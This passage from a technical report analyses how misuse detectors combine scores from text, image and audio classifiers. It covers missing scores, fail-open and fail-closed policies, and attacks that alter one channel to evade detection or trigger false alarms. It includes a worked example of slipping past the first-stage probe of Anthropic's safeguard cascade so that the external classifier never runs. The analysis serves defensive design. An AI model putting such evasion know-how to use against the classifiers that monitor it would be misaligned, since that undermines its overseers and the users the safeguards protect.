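A channel may be missing by chance, such as when a server times out. Its absence can also depend on the kind of item, since text-only posts never have an image and long videos time out more often than short ones. A sender can also remove a channel on purpose.

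Statisticians use a similar classification, due to Donald Rubin. Ding and Ross (2010), in *When Data Goes Missing*, and Dale, Jain and Ross (2024), in *On Missing Scores in Evolving Multibiometric Systems*, apply it to biometric scores:

- Data are *missing completely at random* if their absence is unrelated to any of the data, observed or not.
- They are *missing at random*, a confusing name, if their absence depends only on data that were observed.
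- They are *missing not at random* if their absence depends on the missing value itself. Dale and colleagues' example is a patient who skips a drug test to avoid a positive result.

When a score's absence depends on the kind of item, the score can be either missing at random or missing not at random, in Rubin's terms. In Anthropic's production system, for instance, the external classifier's scores are missing at random because the probe's score explains why that classifier did not run. But if an image classifier tends to time out on crowded, chaotic pictures, which are more often violent, its scores are missing not at random because their absence depends on what they would have been.

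The scores alone usually can't show which case applies, because that depends on the missing values. But operators can record whether a score is missing because the post had no image, the file was unreadable or processing timed out. They can also rerun the classifier on a sample of failures to see what it would have returned.

A detector should account for whether a missing image score changes the odds of misuse. The log-likelihood ratio for a missing score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of misuse posts that lack an image score to the share of benign posts that lack one. If both shares are 10%, it is 0. If the share is 20% for misuse posts and 10% for benign posts, it is 0.69, which raises the example post's log-odds of misuse to 0.59 and gets it flagged. If the shares are 5% and 10%, it is −0.69, and the post's probability of misuse falls to 31%.

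### The neutral value

*Fusion in Multibiometric Identification Systems* (Nandakumar, Jain and Ross, 2009) describes a system that identifies people from several biometric scores. The system multiplies the likelihood ratios from its matchers, the programs that compare two faces or fingerprints, and picks the enrolled person with the highest product. If a matcher has no score for someone, the system uses the neutral value, a likelihood ratio of 1 (logarithm 0). This is right if the matchers' scores are independent within each class (match and non-match) and a missing score is not evidence for either class.

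This method can also train on data with gaps, because it estimates each matcher's likelihood ratios separately. Discarding every incomplete item before training wastes usable scores and, as Dale and colleagues point out, can bias the result, for instance when one sensor fails more often than the others.

Nandakumar and colleagues tested the method on scores from two face matchers for 3,000 people, deleting some scores at random. Identification rates fell only slightly when less than 10% of the data was missing, but significantly at 25%. On a smaller dataset of 517 people, deleting 10% lowered the rates significantly. They attribute that fall partly to having too few scores left to estimate the likelihood ratios well, so the neutral value does not account for the whole loss.

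The neutral value is 0 only on a log-likelihood-ratio scale. In the earlier Platt scaling example, a raw image score s had a log-likelihood ratio of 1.5s − 0.5, so the neutral raw score was 0.33. A raw score of 0 would have counted slightly against misuse.

*Addressing missing values in kernel-based multimodal biometric fusion using neutral point substitution* (Poh, Windridge and colleagues, 2010) applies the idea to support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. The method replaces a missing channel with a point that favours neither class. Training accounts for this neutral point implicitly, so the operator doesn't need to calculate it.

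### Intercepts, thresholds and weights

Take three independent channels like those in the earlier normal-distribution example, with scores that average 0 for benign posts and 2 for misuse. A score s from any of them has a log-likelihood ratio of 2s − 2. At a base rate of 1%, the combiner is therefore

log-odds of misuse = −10.60 + 2(s₁ + s₂ + s₃)

The intercept is the sum of the prior, −4.60, and −2 for each channel. When a channel is missing, its −2 also has to be removed, which makes the intercept −8.60 when two channels remain and −6.60 when one remains. An operator who keeps the old intercept and fills in a score of 0 is treating the missing channel as if it had returned a typical benign score.

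The threshold may need to change too. Many systems average whatever scores are available, and an average of fewer scores is noisier, so more benign items exceed a fixed threshold. The table shows the effect of losing scores after the operator has set the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate with all three channels. The detection rate with all three is 65%.

| Treatment of missing scores | One channel missing: false positives | One missing: detection | Two missing: false positives | Two missing: detection |
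|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the available scores | 0.6% | 62% | 3.7% | 59% |
| Fill in the benign average | 0.008% | 17% | under 0.001% | 0.04% |
| Fill in the neutral value | 0.10% | 40% | 0.04% | 9% |
| Neutral value and a new threshold | 0.1% | 40% | 0.1% | 14% |

Averaging seems to preserve detection, but with two channels missing it flags 37 times as many benign posts as intended. Using the neutral value keeps the rate of flagged benign posts close to the intended rate when one channel is missing. When two are missing, it flags too few posts, and lowering the threshold recovers some detection.

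This applies to operators who want the same false-positive rate for every set of channels. An operator who instead weighs the harm of missed misuse against the harm of a wrong flag can keep one threshold on calibrated log-odds, because a 40% probability of misuse carries the same risk however many channels were used to estimate it.

When channels are correlated within each class, the weights must also change if one channel is missing. In the earlier case, where every pair of the example post's three channels had a correlation of 0.5, the combiner had to halve the sum of the log-likelihood ratios. Without the image, it should divide the sum by 1.5 instead, which gives the correct probability of misuse, 17%. The three-channel weights give 9% because they still correct for overlap with the missing image.

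Overall error rates can hide these problems. If 90% of posts have all three channels and 10% have only one, the overall detection rate is 60%, but the rate for posts with one channel is only 14%. In *How to handle missing data in robust multi-biometrics verification*, Wang, Li and Wang (2011) argue that the usual false-accept and false-reject rates are insufficient for systems that must work with any combination of missing channels. An operator should at least report both rates for each common combination.

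### Imputing the missing score

Imputation replaces a missing score with a prediction. The simplest prediction is the channel's average, which is a bad choice when misuse is rare. If image log-likelihood ratios average 2 for misuse and −2 for benign posts, the overall average at a base rate of 1% is −1.96. Using that average for the example post lowers its probability of misuse to 11%, almost as low as the stray 0.001 took it.

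A more careful method predicts the missing score from the post's other scores. It assumes that the relationship between channels hasn't changed since training and that, among posts with the same other scores, whether the score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. But if channels are independent within each class, the text and audio scores can predict the image score only by indicating whether the post is misuse, and the combiner has already counted that evidence. For example, if text and audio give a post a 95% probability of misuse, the expected image score is 1.8, and adding it raises the probability to 99% without any new evidence.

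Imputation is still convenient, because it lets an operator keep a combiner that requires every score. Ding and Ross compared four imputation methods on face, fingerprint and hand measurements from 50 people. They trained the methods on half the data, deleted scores at random from the rest, imputed the missing scores, and added up the results. The table gives the share of genuine users accepted when the system wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors. That share was 99.1% with complete data and 83.3% with the fingerprint alone.

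| Imputation method | 10% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|
| One best prediction from a normal distribution | 94.2% | 86.6% |
| Several random draws from a normal distribution, combined | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| One random draw from a mixture of normal distributions | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Copy from the most similar simulated item | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Replacing each missing score with its single best prediction gave the worst results. Scores imputed this way lie exactly on a regression line, without the natural variation of real scores, so they overstate how closely the channels agree.

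Two of the methods did better with half the scores missing than the system did with complete data. This is suspicious because an imputed score can't add evidence about the person. Imputation may have helped because a plain sum gives weak channels too much weight, and some of their noisy scores were replaced with predictions based on better channels. The small sample may also have contributed. Ding and Ross noticed that combining several draws distorted the scores of individual channels when half the scores were missing, and they preferred copying from simulated items.

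Dale and colleagues tested imputation with up to 90% of scores missing, which can happen when an organisation adds a new sensor or merges two databases. Their best method fills each gap with an average, then repeatedly re-predicts each channel from the others, using the items with the most similar scores. On a dataset of faces and fingerprints, verification accuracy after imputation was close to the accuracy with complete data, even when 90% of one channel's scores were missing. On images of the eye, imputation usually recovered only part of the accuracy lost to missing scores.

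Without imputation, their system averaged the available scores. On the face and fingerprint data, it did very badly even when only 10% of the scores for the right fingerprint were missing. A likely explanation is that it applied one threshold to averages over different sets of channels, as in the first row of the earlier table. If so, much of the benefit of imputation came from putting complete and incomplete items on the same scale, which filling in a neutral value could also have done.

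### Missing indicators and separate combiners

A missing indicator is an extra input that equals 1 when a channel is absent and 0 otherwise. The operator sets the missing score to 0, and the combiner learns a coefficient for the indicator. In the three-channel example, that coefficient would be 2 plus the log-likelihood ratio of the absence. The 2 cancels the channel's share of the intercept. The combiner therefore learns the neutral value and the evidence from absence in one step.

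Using a plain indicator for a missing channel assumes that absence will mean the same thing in future traffic as it did in training, and that it only shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount. If text is more informative in text-only posts, for example, the indicator can't raise the weight on text. The operator would have to add another input, the product of the indicator and the text score.

Training a separate combiner for each set of channels lets the whole combiner, including its weights, vary with the channels available. Three channels need seven combiners, five need 31 and ten need 1,023. An earlier system trained a support vector machine for every combination, which Nandakumar and colleagues criticise as inefficient and impossible to scale. With three channels and logistic regression, however, the computation is trivial.

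Getting enough labelled data is a bigger obstacle, and how many labelled posts the operator needs depends on why channels go missing. If images are missing by chance, the operator can train the text-and-audio combiner on complete posts and ignore their image scores. If posts without images also differ from complete posts in other ways, the training set needs labelled posts that were made without images. When those are scarce, the operator can start from the weights learned from complete posts and penalise changes to them during training.

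The biometric studies so far all use separate classifiers, and the combiner needs only a few numbers to describe each channel. Removing an image from the input of a jointly trained model is harder because the model's internal calculations may depend on it.

### Joint models that lose a channel

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, trained nine kinds of model on three datasets: Hateful Memes, chest X-rays with reports, and pictures paired with statements that may or may not follow from them. They compared each model trained on text and images with a similar model trained on text alone. When both were given only text, the text-only model did better in all 27 comparisons.

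Removing the images lowered the joint models' F1 scores by an average of 4.7 points. Text-only models scored only about 1.4 points below the joint models with both channels, so the loss of image information explains only about that much of the drop. The other 3.3 points come from training the joint models to rely on an image always being present.

On Hateful Memes, the text-only model's advantage over the model missing its images was under 1.4 points for eight of the nine kinds of model. It was 10.8 points for the ninth, which uses cross-attention to let each channel influence how the model processes the other. The small gaps are hard to interpret because most of the scores were between 66 and 69. If half the memes are hateful, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 67 for the hateful class, so some of these models may have had little ability to detect hateful memes in the first place. On the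 pictures with statements, the cross-attention model scored 66.4 without images, while its text-only counterpart scored 81.9.

Losing the text instead caused the same problem. Sui and colleagues found that the cross-attention model, given only images, did worse than an image-only model on all three datasets.

Their remedy edits one layer of the joint model to make it more like the text-only one. On the pictures with statements, this raised the cross-attention model's score on text alone from 66.4 to 74.4 and hardly changed its score with both channels. But the edit requires a trained text-only model, which scores 81.9. An operator who can store both models would do better to switch to the text-only one whenever the image is missing.

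### Training with channels randomly dropped

Developers can also prepare a model for missing channels by randomly hiding some of them during training. This assumes that the pattern of hidden channels in training resembles the pattern of missing channels in use. An operator can do the same for a combiner by blanking random scores in its training table, but the resulting weights are a compromise between different sets of channels. Fitting a separate logistic regression for each set takes little compute, so randomly hiding channels is more useful for joint models.

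*UniSafe* (Antar, Ador and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of hateful memes. Pretrained encoders turn the image and the text into lists of numbers, and small trained networks convert both lists to a common format. The system averages whichever lists are available and passes the result to a single classifier. During training, it drops each channel with a probability of 30%, but never both at once.

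The researchers compared UniSafe with a fallback system, which uses one model when both channels are present and an image-only or text-only model when one channel is missing. They call the two-channel model "late fusion", but it is early fusion in this report's terminology because it joins embeddings. They also tested a model that receives zeros for a missing channel, plus an indicator that the channel is missing. The table gives AUROC on 500 memes, averaged over three training runs.

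| Available channels | Fallback system | UniSafe | UniSafe without dropping | Zeros and indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 0.685 | 0.687 | 0.689 | 0.684 |
| Image only | 0.652 | 0.651 | 0.642 | 0.646 |
| Text only | 0.646 | 0.649 | 0.648 | 0.645 |

UniSafe did about as well as the fallback system, with one model instead of three. Antar and colleagues conclude that dropping channels is the main source of its robustness. In the table, dropping channels raises the score by 0.009 on images alone and 0.001 on text alone, and lowers it by 0.003 when both channels are present.

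These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. With 500 memes, about half of them hateful, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Testing every system on the same memes makes the comparisons more precise, but three training runs don't show how the ranking would change on other memes. All the systems are also weak detectors, so the results are weak evidence of how much a good joint model would lose.

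Sui and colleagues provide stronger evidence for this kind of training. They retrained three of their models on the pictures paired with statements, teaching each to answer both with and without the image.

| Model | Text alone, before | Text alone, after | Both channels, before | Both channels, after | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 66.4 | 79.9 | 86.6 | 85.7 | 81.9 |
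| CLIP with averaged embeddings | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 76.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 77.5 |

Retraining recovered most of the loss but lowered performance by about one point when both channels were present. None of the retrained models quite matched its text-only counterpart, so the fallback system was still the most accurate when the image was missing, though a single retrained model is simpler to run.

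A joint model can also impute a missing channel. In *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens*, Reza, Patil and colleagues (2025) train each channel's encoder to produce a stand-in for the other channel's summary, and also drop channels at random during training. In one test, recognising 101 kinds of food from a picture and text, their model got 94.5% right with both channels, 85.3% with text alone and 75.7% with the picture alone. An older joint model got 85.8% with text alone but 4.7% with the picture alone. An operator should therefore test the loss of each channel separately.

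Sometimes an operator leaves out a channel on purpose. Zhao, Palani and colleagues describe an earlier project at the streaming company Twitch in *Multimodal Guidance Network for Missing-Modality Inference in Content Moderation* (2023). They improved an image classifier by using text during training. Their dataset had about 150,000 images from streams, each with a caption built from details such as the stream's title and the streamer's history. The captions helped the model learn which parts of an image mattered. After training, the classifier needed only the image, which saved time and computation.

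Accuracy at detecting real violence rose from 96.8% to 98.1% or 98.3%, depending on whether the text encoder was also trained. The published precision and detection rates imply that about a quarter of the test images were violent, and that in the 98.3% version detection rose from 93.5% to 95.5% while the false-positive rate fell from 2.0% to 0.7%. Even at 0.7%, most flags would be wrong if violence were as rare as it is on Facebook.

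### When the sender removes a channel

These experiments removed channels at random or from every item, so they can't show how well a detector works when senders choose what to remove. If a missing channel is given a neutral value, removing it lowers the combined score by at most the amount the channel would have added. For the example post, this is 2.5, just enough to avoid a flag. A sender who alters the image instead may lower the combined score further, because the image's score can then fall below 0.

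A learned missing indicator can increase how much an attacker gains by removing a channel. Suppose most posts without images are harmless text posts, so the combiner has learned a log-likelihood ratio of −0.69 for a missing image. Removing the image then lowers the example post's log-odds by 3.19, from 2.40 to −0.79. The indicator was accurate for the training data, but it also lowers the score when senders start removing images to hide misuse.

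A sender who removes a channel often loses part of the message too. Removing a soundtrack also removes any threat spoken on it, and a harmless photograph with a hateful caption is no longer hateful without the caption. The problem is more serious when people can see or hear a channel that the classifier can't process. An operator should therefore use different indicators for "no image attached" and "image attached but not scored".

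If people who post misuse often cause such failures, a missing score is itself evidence of misuse. Suppose image scores are missing from 50% of misuse posts and 10% of benign ones. The log-likelihood ratio of a missing score is then 1.61, which raises the example post's log-odds of misuse from −0.10 to 1.51, a probability of 82%.

Using this evidence flags more innocent users. In the three-channel example, with two channels remaining, it raises detection among posts without image scores from 42% to 64%, but also raises the false-positive rate from 0.12% to 0.7%. The estimate also goes out of date when senders change their behaviour.

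A cautious compromise is never to treat a missing score as evidence of innocence when the sender can control whether it is missing. If the combiner had learned a value of −0.69 for a missing score, the operator would replace it with 0. In the same example, the false-positive rate among posts without image scores would rise from 0.05% to 0.12%, but senders would no longer get the 0.69 reduction for removing an image.

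### Passing, blocking or holding an item when a classifier fails

When a classifier fails, an operator can let the item through (failing open), block it (failing closed), hold it until the classifier works again, or decide from the remaining channels.

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, of which 1% are misuse, and its image classifier fails at random on 5,000. About 50 of these are misuse and 4,950 benign. The table uses the three equally good channels from before and a threshold of even odds. It assumes the classifier eventually works on every post the operator holds.

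| Policy | Misuse published | Benign posts stopped | Posts delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all 5,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Decide from text and audio | 29 | 6 | 0 |
| Hold posts with log-odds above −4, pass the rest | 18 | 5 | 300 |
| Hold all 5,000 | 17 | 6 | 5,000 |
| Block all 5,000 | 0 | 4,950 | 0 |

When the image score is missing, deciding from text and audio is clearly better than passing every post. Holding only the posts whose result the image could plausibly change is almost as accurate as holding all of them, and it delays 300 posts instead of 5,000. A post whose text and audio give log-odds below −4 doesn't need to be held, because it would need an image score above 4 to be flagged, which is unlikely even for misuse.

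Blocking every post with a missing channel would stop about 4,950 benign posts, more than four times as many as the detector wrongly flags among the other 995,000. At a base rate of 1%, this makes sense only if publishing one misuse post is more than 99 times as bad as blocking a benign one. That may be true of instructions for making a biological weapon, but it is very unlikely to be true of spam.

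The balance changes if senders cause the failures. Suppose they add another 500 misuse posts that the image classifier can't process, so that 10% of the failures are misuse. Passing every failed post would then publish 550 misuse posts. The prior log-odds for a failed post rise from −4.60 to −2.20, and the example post reaches 2.30, or a 91% probability of misuse, on its text and audio alone. Blocking every failed post would be justified if publishing a misuse post were more than nine times as bad as blocking a legitimate one.

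How disruptive it is to hold an item depends on the system. A platform can delay an ordinary post for a few minutes, but delaying a live stream amounts to blocking it. A language model can make the user wait while a classifier retries. A malware scanner can quarantine a file until a second scan, though this may stop someone's work. When a fingerprint reader fails, the person can try again or show another form of identification, whereas failing open would admit an impostor.

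Holding and blocking posts also give attackers a reason to cause widespread failures. Someone who overloads the image classifier could delay or block everyone's posts, or, if the system fails open, let misuse through. An operator can limit both risks by alerting staff when the failure rate rises and by capping how many failures one account can cause before its posts go to manual review.

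## How one altered score moves the combined score

An attacker who alters a channel can do more damage than one who removes it, because the altered score can cancel evidence from the other channels.

### The flip margin

A linear combiner flags an item when

b + w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K > T

where T is the threshold. If an attacker changes only channel i's score, by an amount Δ, all the other terms stay the same, so

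change in combined score = w_i × Δ

An item's margin is the distance between its combined score and the threshold. To flip the decision, the attacker has to move s_i in the right direction by more than margin/w_i.

The example post has combined log-odds of 2.40, a threshold of 0 and weights of 1, so its margin is 2.40.

| Channel altered | Original log-likelihood ratio | The post escapes below | Likelihood ratio at that point |
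|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Image | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Audio | 1.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 |

The post passes once its text score falls just below 0.6, even though that score is still mildly suspicious. If the attacker lowers the text score to −4.0, it cancels the image's 2.5 and the audio's 1.5, and the combined log-odds return to −4.60, the 1% prior.

The larger a score's weight, the less an attacker has to change it to avoid being flagged. In the Platt scaling example, the image's log-likelihood ratio was 1.5 times its raw score, minus 0.5, so the raw score needs to fall by only 2.40/1.5 = 1.6, from 2.0 to 0.4. A higher threshold also helps the attacker. For the operator who flags only at log-odds of 2.20, the margin is 0.20, and the text score only has to drop to just under 2.8.

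Adding channels makes evasion harder, but one channel can still outweigh all the others because log-likelihood ratios have no lower bound. A fourth channel with a log-likelihood ratio of 2.0 would raise the margin to 4.40, and the text score would then have to fall below −1.4 for the post to evade detection. But at even prior odds, a text classifier that outputs a probability of 0.0001 contributes −9.2, which outweighs the 7.0 that the example post's three channels originally contributed together.

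One channel can also feed several classifiers. The team in the TikTok sexism competition ran one classifier on the soundtrack and another on a transcript of it, so a change to the speech could move both scores. The combined score would move by the sum of the two weighted changes. An operator should therefore add the weights of every classifier that depends on a channel when estimating how much an attacker could gain by altering that channel.

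The next table shows the effect on a whole population of items, using the three equally good channels from the last section. The threshold gives a 0.1% false-positive rate without an attack, and changes are measured in within-class standard deviations.

| Change in one channel's score | Detection rate if attackers lower it on misuse | False-positive rate if attackers raise it on benign items |
|---|---|---|
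| None | 65% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 65% |

Changing one channel's score by 2 makes the average misuse item look like the average benign one in that channel. After a change of 4, the three channels together detect less misuse than the 14% that one unattacked channel would detect alone. If the operator knew which channel was under attack and replaced its score with the neutral value, detection would be 40%.

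### Other rules on the same post

The fixed rules respond very differently to the same change. As before, the probabilities in this table assume even prior odds.

| Rule | Original result | Text score at −4.0 | Text score as low as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-odds (product rule) | 99.9% | 50% | 0% |
| Mean of probabilities | 90% | 59% | 58% |
| Minimum | 82% | 2% | 0% |
| Maximum | 95% | 92% | 92% |
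| Median | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| Vote | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Adding log-odds lets one extreme score dominate. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect when that score is a probability of zero. Less extreme scores also have a strong influence, as in an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) with two forecasts, 0.001 and 0.5. Averaging their log-odds gives about 0.03, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.25.

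This sensitivity is useful when the forecasts are honest. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), experts estimate which of three beds a monster is under. Averaging the probabilities gives the third bed 49.98%, but averaging on the logarithmic scale gives it 94.6%, because the experts' very low probabilities for the other beds count for more on that scale. According to the thesis, logarithmic averaging also typically does better on real forecasts, so an operator who gives it up to resist attacks loses some accuracy on ordinary traffic.

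Some systems multiply only the probabilities of misuse, without comparing the result with the product of the probabilities of benign use. Kittler and colleagues note that the product of the misuse probabilities can never exceed the smallest of them. One channel can therefore clear an item by itself, as it can when the system takes the minimum score, but it cannot get an item flagged by itself.

With k channels, changing one probability moves the mean by at most 1/k. This limit protects an item only if its mean is more than 1/k from the threshold. With three channels, one probability of 0 keeps the mean at or below 2/3, however suspicious the other two are. One channel can therefore clear any item if the threshold is above 2/3, and can get any item flagged if it is below 1/3. With two channels, both cut-offs are 1/2, so apart from ties, one channel can always do at least one of the two. Alexandre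 and colleagues proved that the mean and product rules make the same decisions for two classifiers at even odds, so the mean offers no more protection than the product there.

The maximum ignores reassuring scores from other channels. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) apply the same reasoning to the features of a single Android app, such as the permissions it requests. If a detector sums the evidence from these features, an attacker can add harmless-looking ones until they outweigh the malicious ones. Adding features cannot lower the score if the detector takes the maximum instead.

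### Evasion and induced false alarms

An attacker may want the system to pass misuse (evasion) or to flag benign items. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) classifies evasion as an integrity violation and blocking legitimate users as an availability violation.

Researchers have paid more attention to evasion than to attacks that cause false alarms. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) listed the "red herring" attack, in which someone sends junk to cause false alarms. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) said that availability attacks on a trained classifier were possible in some applications but not of interest at the time. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated attacks that use adversarial prompts or corrupted training data to make a language model's safeguards block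 legitimate users' requests.

A rule that makes evasion harder may make false alarms easier to trigger, and vice versa. The next table uses the same three equally good channels, with each rule's threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate before the attack. The attacker controls one channel completely and can push its score to either extreme.

| Rule | Detection without an attack | Detection with one misuse score at its lowest | False-positive rate with one benign score at its highest |
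|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-likelihood ratios | 65% | 0% | 100% |
| Mean of probabilities | about 57% | 0% | about 2% |
| Minimum | 45% | 0% | 1% |
| Median, or two votes out of three | 45% | 22% | 4% |
| Maximum | 22% | 15% | 100% |

The mean does worse against evasion than its limit of 1/k might suggest. To keep false positives at 0.1%, the operator has to set the threshold at about 0.76. If one of the three scores is 0, the mean can be at most 2/3, so no item is flagged. The high threshold also makes the mean fairly resistant to false alarms.

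The median is the only rule in the table that limits both attacks, but it detects 20 percentage points less misuse than the sum when nobody is attacking. It also helps only against large changes. If the attacker can lower a score by 2 standard deviations, the median detects 23% of misuse and the sum detects 22%. The choice between them depends on how far attackers can move a score in practice, which the next section covers.

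What an attacker can do also depends on who controls the channels. Anyone who posts misuse can alter their own post to evade detection. To get someone else's post flagged, an attacker usually has to change it, for example by tampering with the software that sends it. Attackers can also overload human reviewers without changing anyone else's posts, by sending unusual but harmless posts of their own.

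### Negative weights

Correlation between classifiers can give one of them a negative weight, which lets attackers evade the detector by making that classifier's channel look *more* suspicious. The earlier combination, with weights of 1.2 for the stronger classifier and −0.6 for the weaker one, detected 20% of misuse. If attackers raise the weaker classifier's score on misuse by 2 standard deviations without changing the stronger one's, the combined score falls by 1.2 and detection falls to 1%.

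This matters particularly in malware detection, where attackers tend to add content because removing code could break the program. Herzog and colleagues require that the malware score never fall when a file gains features, a property called monotonicity. They cite a proof by Gimenez and colleagues that monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for robustness to additions. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) similarly recommends a monotonic classifier whose features the attacker can only increase. Even if every base classifier is monotonic, a combiner that gives one of them a negative weight can undo the guarantee.

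Non-negative weights alone don't prevent evasion, because an attacker may still be able to lower a base classifier's score. Making the base classifiers monotonic prevents this when attackers can only add content, but benign features can then no longer lower a file's score. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotonic detector whose detection rate dropped by about 13% as a result, though they report a design that avoids most of this drop.

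### Nonlinear combiners

With a linear combiner, an operator can calculate in advance how an altered score will change the combined score. A nonlinear combiner, such as a decision tree or a neural network, may behave unpredictably on combinations of scores that were rare or absent in training.

An attack on one channel produces such combinations. In the model with three equally good channels, only about one in 3,000 misuse posts and one in 13,000 benign posts have a text score of −4.0 or less, an image score of at least 2.5 and an audio score of at least 1.5. A training set with 1,000 misuse posts would probably include none with these scores.

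Suppose a decision tree checks the text score first and labels every post with a negative score benign, a rule that was nearly always right in training. An attacker who makes the text score negative can then get any post labeled benign. A tree that checks the image score first might flag the same post. The two trees could be equally accurate on held-out data, so the operator could not tell from that accuracy which one is vulnerable.

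A nonlinear combiner can still be the right choice if there are several kinds of misuse. For example, a voice-login system must reject both impostors using their own voices and fake recordings of the right person. Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification* that adding log-likelihood ratios from a speaker recogniser and a detector of fake recordings led to worse decisions than combining them nonlinearly.

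A simple model shows why. Suppose each kind of misuse affects only one classifier's score, and the two scores are otherwise independent. If a share ρ of misuse is of the second kind, the correct log-likelihood ratio is

ln((1 − ρ) × e^LLR₁ + ρ × e^LLR₂)

With ρ = 0.5 and log-likelihood ratios of 6 and −6, plain addition gives 0, but this formula gives 5.3, which at a base rate of 1% means a 67% probability of misuse. The formula behaves much like taking the maximum of the scores, so a low score can't cancel a high one. However, one falsely high score can get a benign item flagged. Unlike the decision trees, the formula has a known shape, so the operator can calculate its output for an unusual combination of scores.

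*Spoofing Attack Detection using the Non-linear Fusion of Sub-band Classifiers* (2020) makes a similar argument about fake speech. Some fakes leave traces at low frequencies and others at high frequencies, so a classifier tuned to one range can score a fake as genuine when a classifier tuned to the other range detects it. Adding the two scores may then cause the combined system to miss the fake.

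### Cascades

In a cascade, the combined score protects only items that reach the combiner. If the first stage can clear items by itself, then

overall detection rate = share of misuse that the first stage does not clear × share of that misuse that the system goes on to flag

Overall detection can't exceed the share of misuse that the first stage escalates, because the second stage only scores escalated items. With two independent classifiers of separation 2, a first stage that escalates 5.5% of benign items escalates 66% of misuse. If attackers lower the first classifier's score by 1 standard deviation, this limit on detection falls to 27%, and if they lower it by 2, it falls to 5.5%.

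The first stage can also reduce how far an attacker has to lower the probe's score. Anthropic's production weights are 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the external classifier. If the probe gives an exchange log-odds of 2 and the external classifier gives it 6 (both invented scores), the combined score is 3.8. With a final threshold of 0, the probe's score would have to fall to about −4.9 to flip the decision. But if the system escalates only exchanges that the probe scores above −3, lowering the probe's score to −3.1 is enough, because the external classifier never runs.

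In the two-threshold cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, a high score from the first-stage probe can also cause a false alarm by itself. Sending high-scoring requests to the language model as well would avoid this, but would require more computation.

*WebOverlay* (2026) measured the detection limit on 2,364 web pages without an attacker. It used a small image classifier as the first stage of a system for detecting pop-ups and other overlays.

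| Pages passed to the second stage | Overlays that reached it |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | 100% |
| 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 62.6% | 79.0% |
| 36.4% | 60.2% |

This first stage was a poor classifier, so the system lost many overlays whenever it saved much computation. A better first stage can still fail on attacks that differ from its training data. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) trained a small language model, ModernBERT, to screen web requests, leaving one family of attacks out of the training data at a time. The model was allowed to escalate 5% of benign requests. When path traversal, which tries to reach files outside the permitted folders, was left out, the model escalated only 50–81% of those attacks across ten training runs. When training included path traversal, it escalated nearly all of the same requests.

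False alarms in the first stage can also weaken the second. Kisielewicz and colleagues padded benign requests with meaningless parameters and found that Clef, a commercial model for quick yes-or-no decisions, escalated 97% of them. Suppose a system normally escalates 5% of its traffic, and an attacker adds padded requests equal to 10% of normal traffic. The second stage's workload almost triples, from 5 to 14.7 items for every 100 normal requests. If the operator raises the first stage's threshold to cope, more real attacks will never reach the second stage.

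### Modality sabotage

Even without an attacker, a confident error in one channel can override the other channels. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, call this modality sabotage. They studied it in systems that use language models to recognise emotions in video clips. One model call judged the words, another the sound, another the images, and a fourth all three together. Each gave possible emotions confidence scores of up to 100, and the system added the scores for each emotion.

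A channel counts as a potential saboteur when its top answer is wrong and has at least 70% of that channel's total confidence. Sabotage succeeds if the combined answer is the same wrong answer. Audio was the main potential saboteur, and text contributed most to correct answers.

Adding confidence scores limits each channel's influence, but one confident channel can still outweigh several less confident ones. Suppose the audio gives "angry" 90 points and "sad" none, while the text, images and joint judgment give "sad" 45, 35 and 35 points and "angry" 10 each. "Angry" wins by 120 points to 115, although three of the four judgments scored "sad" higher.

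Zhang and colleagues also had each model call rate the quality of its input, and tried giving less weight to inputs with low ratings. This had little effect and often made the results worse. With one model on MELD, a set of clips from a television sitcom, it reduced accuracy by eight percentage points. A channel that is wrong with high confidence may also give a poor input a high quality rating.

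These results show that confident errors occur, but not how often one channel causes a wrong decision. According to the paper, several channels may support the same wrong answer, so even successful sabotage doesn't prove that one channel caused the error. The systems' combined answers were right in only 23–45% of cases, and none of the tests involved misuse.

Other systems that combine predictions or scores have similar failures. *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion* (2014), which combines numerical predictions, warns that one model that is overconfident in a wrong answer is enough to spoil the result. *A Probabilistic Fusion Framework for Spoofing Aware Speaker Verification* (2022) found that when a fake-recording detector's score was simply added to a speaker recogniser's, the detector's score dominated the sum. Calibration would reduce this dominance if it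 came from a difference in scale, but a calibrated classifier can still be confidently wrong about an unusual item.

In the example post, suppose wind noise makes the audio classifier return −3.5 instead of 1.5. The log-odds fall to −2.60, a 7% probability of misuse, and the system misses the post. An operator can look for such cases by taking known misuse that the system missed and replacing one channel's score at a time with the neutral value. Here, replacing the audio score raises the log-odds to 0.90, which is enough for the system to flag the post, so the audio score caused the miss. Replacing the text or image score instead would lower the log-odds further.

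## Experiments with attacks on one channel

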